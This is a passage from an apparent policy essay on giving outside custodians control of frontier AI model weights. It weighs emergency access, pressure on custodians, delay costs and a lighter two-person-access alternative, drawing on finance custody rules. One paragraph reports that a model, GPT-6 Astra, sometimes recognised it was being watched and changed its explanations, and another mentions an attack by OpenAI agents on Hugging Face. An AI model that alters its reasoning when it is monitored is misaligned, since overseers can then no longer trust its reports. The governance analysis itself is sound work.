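Reviewing emergency access afterwards is reasonable when someone only runs the model, because the access ends on Sunday night and the logs record what happened. A later review cannot undo copying, so no emergency should allow readable weights to leave the machines. The laboratory can keep encrypted backups in several places in case of fire.

Emergency access would make the chief executive's task easier because he would need to win over only one custodian instead of both. If he has a 10 per cent chance with each, as assumed earlier, his chance of success rises from 1 per cent to 19 per cent. The limits on time and machines would therefore have to contain most of the damage.

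The law should also exclude some reasons, such as a rival's product launch, just as the SEC's 2026 proposal excludes high custodian fees as a reason for holding crypto keys.

Under the draft, the chief executive would sign a statement of his reasons before the custodian released the key. MF Global's last week shows why the statement should come first. Its staff moved customers' money first, and JPMorgan never received the written assurance it had asked for.

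The custodian and the laboratory would also need to rehearse the procedure. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies and governments develop emergency procedures together for threats that get past the usual controls. A custodian that has never practised with the laboratory might spend the hour trying to confirm the caller's identity.

### Replacing or pressuring the custodians

Madoff hired an auditor who depended on his fees. The chief executive could not do the same, because the regulator assigns the custodians and pays them from a levy. But he could sue the custodians, hire away their best reviewers, or tell the newspapers that each refusal was making the country lose its lead in AI. Fear of a lawsuit apparently helped keep SEC examiners away from the funds that invested with Madoff, and a custodian with a few dozen reviewers might be just as wary of a laboratory worth a trillion dollars.

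Congress could protect custodians from liability for good-faith refusals and bar their staff from working for the laboratory for two years after leaving. It could let the regulator replace a custodian only for published reasons that a court could review. Custodians could list every informal approach from the laboratory in the monthly statement. These measures would make pressure riskier and more visible, but a reviewer who hoped for a job in the industry might still be lenient even if no one had approached her.

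Political pressure is harder to prevent. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that in July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A government used to that role would probably expect custodians to listen to it. It could also fill the regulator with allies and call this a precaution against coups. Unless it seized the weights, it would need the laboratory's help to unlock a model. A chief executive with the government's support might be happy to help, and the rule would then depend on the custodians' staff and the courts.

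### Authorised use for bad purposes

In all six cases the chief executive breaks the rule or tries to get around it, but he could do a great deal of harm without breaking it.

Suppose the teacher's adviser tells the bank to spend $50,000 of her savings on shares in his brother's company that are worth $10,000. The bank buys the shares and puts them in her account. He has not taken anything from the account, but she has lost $40,000. The custody rule would not have stopped the purchase, though other laws require advisers to be loyal to their clients and may punish him.

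In 2023 the SEC proposed extending custody to cover trading. Law360's *SEC's Proposed Custody Rule Changes And What They Mean* explains that authority to choose a client's investments would have counted as custody even if the adviser could not obtain possession of them, a departure from the SEC's 2003 position. According to BCLP's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Expansion of Custody Rule*, the proposal had a limited exemption from the surprise examination for advisers whose trades all settled by "delivery versus payment", in which cash leaves the account only as the securities arrive. The brother's shares could have been delivered that way without anyone questioning their value.

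The 2026 proposal's trading exception limits where an adviser can send assets. According to Proskauer, the adviser may trade only through designated accounts in the client's name, or by transfers that the issuer records in that name. The adviser cannot have authority to send assets to itself or its affiliates, and can send them to anyone else only at the client's direction and in connection with trading. These conditions do not prevent bad investment decisions.

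A chief executive has similar freedom with an approved model. Even with its filters and logs running, he could ask it how to weaken his own board, win an election for an ally, or improve the software in military drones. No weights would move, and the custodians would see only a routine release. Toh (2026) of the Brennan Center argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. Stix and colleagues found that governance of such internal use appeared to be absent. But they also examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than a public release. Some existing and proposed laws might therefore cover the chief executive's conduct even though a custody rule would not.

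### How much the key-release conditions can add

A supporter of custody could reply that a custodian of weights can control use more closely than a bank can. The teacher's agreement could bar her adviser from putting more than 10 per cent of her savings into one company or buying anything from his family, and the bank could check each order against those limits. A key-release policy can name the permitted software and model version, and a machine can enforce it at every start-up.

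Suppose the policy for version 7 of a model allows one software package, with filters and logs, on up to 500 machines for 30 days. The software lets each account run at most 200 copies at once. The chief executive cannot quietly switch to version 8, remove a filter or run 100,000 copies overnight. These limits would prevent much of what Forethought fears from exclusive access.

An executive could get around each person's limit on copies with the help of loyal staff. If 50 of them each used their full allowance of 200 copies for him, he would have 10,000. The custodians could cap the company's total internal use, but its researchers would have to share that cap.

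The policy also cannot identify a user's purpose. A security engineer and an attacker may both ask the model to list the weak points in a network. A filter that blocked the chief executive's requests for help with political strategy would also block similar requests from customers who run lawful campaigns.

Research is the hardest area. Software that serves customers can stay the same for weeks, but researchers rewrite their programs every day, often in general-purpose tools that run whatever code they type. If the custodians approve such a tool, they can tell almost nothing from its fingerprint about what researchers will do with it, though the tool can still keep the weights inside the machine. Researchers also get each new model months before customers do, so the conditions are loosest where an executive would have the most to gain.

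There would be a great many logs to read. According to Mother Jones, outside investigators of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement and reliability were significantly worse than human researchers'. One investigator said the agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong. A model's own reasoning may not be a reliable guide either. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that in tests the model sometimes recognised that it was being watched and changed its explanations. OpenAI also said that Astra still struggled to hide its reasoning during complex tasks.

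Conditions on key release can therefore control which model an executive uses, which filters apply and how many machines it runs on. Oversight of what the executive uses the model for would still be left to directors, employees and other laws.

### What the delay would cost

In finance, a client can sign a standing letter of authorization, which lets her adviser send money to a payee she has named without asking her each time. Proskauer notes that under the 2026 proposal, an adviser whose custody arose only from such a letter would not need a surprise examination, though the rule's other requirements would still apply. Weights custody would need similar standing rules, letting the custodians approve a piece of software, a team and a number of machines once rather than for each use.

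Standing rules would save reviewers a lot of time. If a laboratory made 1,000 requests a week that would otherwise need approval, and each took 27 minutes to review, as in the 2024 trial with Anthropic, reviewing them all would take each custodian 450 hours a week. If standing rules covered 98 per cent of them, the remaining 20 would take nine hours. The trial involved a very simple test, so real reviews might take ten times as long, or 90 hours a week, which two or three full-time reviewers at each custodian could manage.

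The laboratory's concern is how long it has to wait. Suppose a model takes 180 days from the start of training to release, and six exceptions could each hold up the whole project. Four are for ordinary software, with a limit of two working days, and two are for a model without safeguards, with a limit of ten.

| How the requests go | Working days lost | Calendar days lost |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes the full time allowed, one after another | 28 | About 39 |
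| Each takes half the time allowed, one after another | 14 | About 20 |
| The laboratory files the two safeguard-free requests early, and the others take half the time allowed | 4 | About 6 |

The delay is therefore between 3 and 22 per cent of the project. A laboratory that plans its safety tests should come near the lower figure, since it knows months ahead that it will need a model without safeguards. Encrypting the work would also add up to five days to a 90-day training run, based on the slowdown of less than 5 per cent that Trask and colleagues estimated.

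These figures leave out the experiments that researchers would skip to avoid filling in a form. Nobody can estimate that loss in advance, and it may be the larger one.

### Rivals that the rule does not bind

If Congress applied the rule to all the leading American laboratories at once, each would lose about the same amount of time, so none would fall behind another, but developers abroad would not be delayed.

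Mozilla's estimate gives a rough idea of what this would mean. Suppose a laboratory is 125 days ahead of a rival not bound by the rule, releases a new generation every 180 days, and would otherwise keep its lead. If custody sets it back 39 days per generation, the lead lasts about three generations. With a 20-day delay, it lasts about six generations, and with a six-day delay, about twenty.

The real loss could be greater. Stix and colleagues expect AI that automates AI research to create a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the companies furthest ahead are best able to extend their lead. A week's delay early on could then set a company back further than a week's delay later. If a laboratory not bound by the rule overtook the others, its executive would have the most dangerous model and no custodian. A rule that slows the companies it covers could therefore move the risk elsewhere instead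 of reducing it.

Race pressure would also affect how laboratories behave under the rule, since a company that is behind has more reason to claim an emergency. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the company's culture put growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to ITPro. The court has not ruled on that claim, but most companies in a race would be tempted to put growth and speed ahead of safety.

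The largest laboratories' views on the rule would need to be read with their commercial interests in mind. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of their safety warnings are sincere, but that cheaper competitors also threaten their business. A rule limited to the biggest spenders would burden these laboratories and spare their cheaper rivals, so they would gain little commercially by supporting it and might exaggerate the delay it would cause.

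The leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it to those that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Congress could instead grant it to those that accept outside custody of their weights. This would bring in companies that value the protection, but it would not reach foreign laboratories or those that preferred to go without it.

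### If the laboratory keeps its own keys

Congress could also pass a less demanding law, modelled on Rule 17f-2 and the SEC's 2026 conditions for advisers who hold crypto keys. The laboratory would keep its weights and the keys to them. Two people would have to approve every access grant, and an outside examiner would make three unannounced visits a year. To avoid the weakness of the vault rules, one of the two approvers would answer to the outside directors rather than the chief executive, and the regulator would choose the examiner.

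Surprise visits alone would catch little. If an executive misused a model and erased the traces after 30 days, three visits a year on random dates would have a 23 per cent chance of at least one falling within that period. Twelve visits would raise the chance to only 64 per cent.

A permanent log would do much more. Each entry could include a fingerprint of the one before, and the laboratory could send the latest fingerprint to the regulator every hour. If anyone later deleted an entry, the fingerprints would no longer match, and the examiner would discover the deletion whenever she came. But the log contains only what the laboratory's software writes in it, so the fingerprints would still match if an engineer copied the weights by a route that the software did not record.

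The examiner would also need better terms than OpenAI's assessors have now. METR said in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones. The four claims that Apollo Research will test at OpenAI, as listed by thezvi, all concern whether models work against their developers, so a law would have to require the examiner to check who had copied, run or altered the models. The law could also adopt one of Apollo's terms, which lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential information but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

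| What the executive tries | Outside custody | Laboratory keeps the keys, with two-person access and surprise examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Stops it, except for older models and physical attacks | The second person can refuse. The log may reveal it later |
| Running a safeguard-free model | Stops secret runs but can miss a false purpose | The two can agree to it. The examiner may find it later |
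| Training or distilling elsewhere | Detects large projects through invoices and misses small ones | The same |
| Rewriting the approved list | Stops it, unless the reviewers overlook a setting | The laboratory can do it, but the log should record the change |
| Claiming an emergency | Limits him to one day on protected machines | The two people decide |
| Replacing or pressuring the gatekeeper | Difficult for him, easier for a government | Difficult only if the directors are independent |
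| Using an approved model for a bad purpose | Misses it, apart from limits on scale | Misses it |

The lighter rule has several advantages. No outsider could lose a key or halt the laboratory's work, and governments would have no custodian to pressure. The rule would also work on today's training clusters and cover the models that laboratories already have. It would add very little delay, so Congress could extend it to smaller developers, and other countries might be more willing to copy it.

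Outside custody costs more, but the added salaries would be small compared with the tens of billions of dollars that laboratories spend on computing. If each of a laboratory's two custodians employed 30 people at $400,000 a year, salaries would total $24 million a year. The greater drawbacks are the delay, the risk of losing a key, and the power it gives to the custodians and whoever can influence them.

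In return, it would prevent some things that the lighter rule could only punish. Under the lighter rule, an examiner who finds in June that the chief executive ran a safeguard-free model in March can report him, and the directors can dismiss him. That prospect might deter an executive who was only tempted. But a chief executive who copied the weights in March would still have them after his dismissal.

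Legal 500 notes that few fund boards have chosen to keep their own securities. Those boards could easily hire a bank instead, but laboratories work with their weights all day, so almost all of them would choose the lighter rule if the law let them.

Congress could phase in the rule, starting with two-person access and a permanent log at every large laboratory. It could then add outside custody, first for finished models small enough to run on machines that engineers already know how to protect. Training clusters would follow once protected hardware worked at that scale. Until then, only two-person access and the log would protect the newest model from an executive who wanted it.
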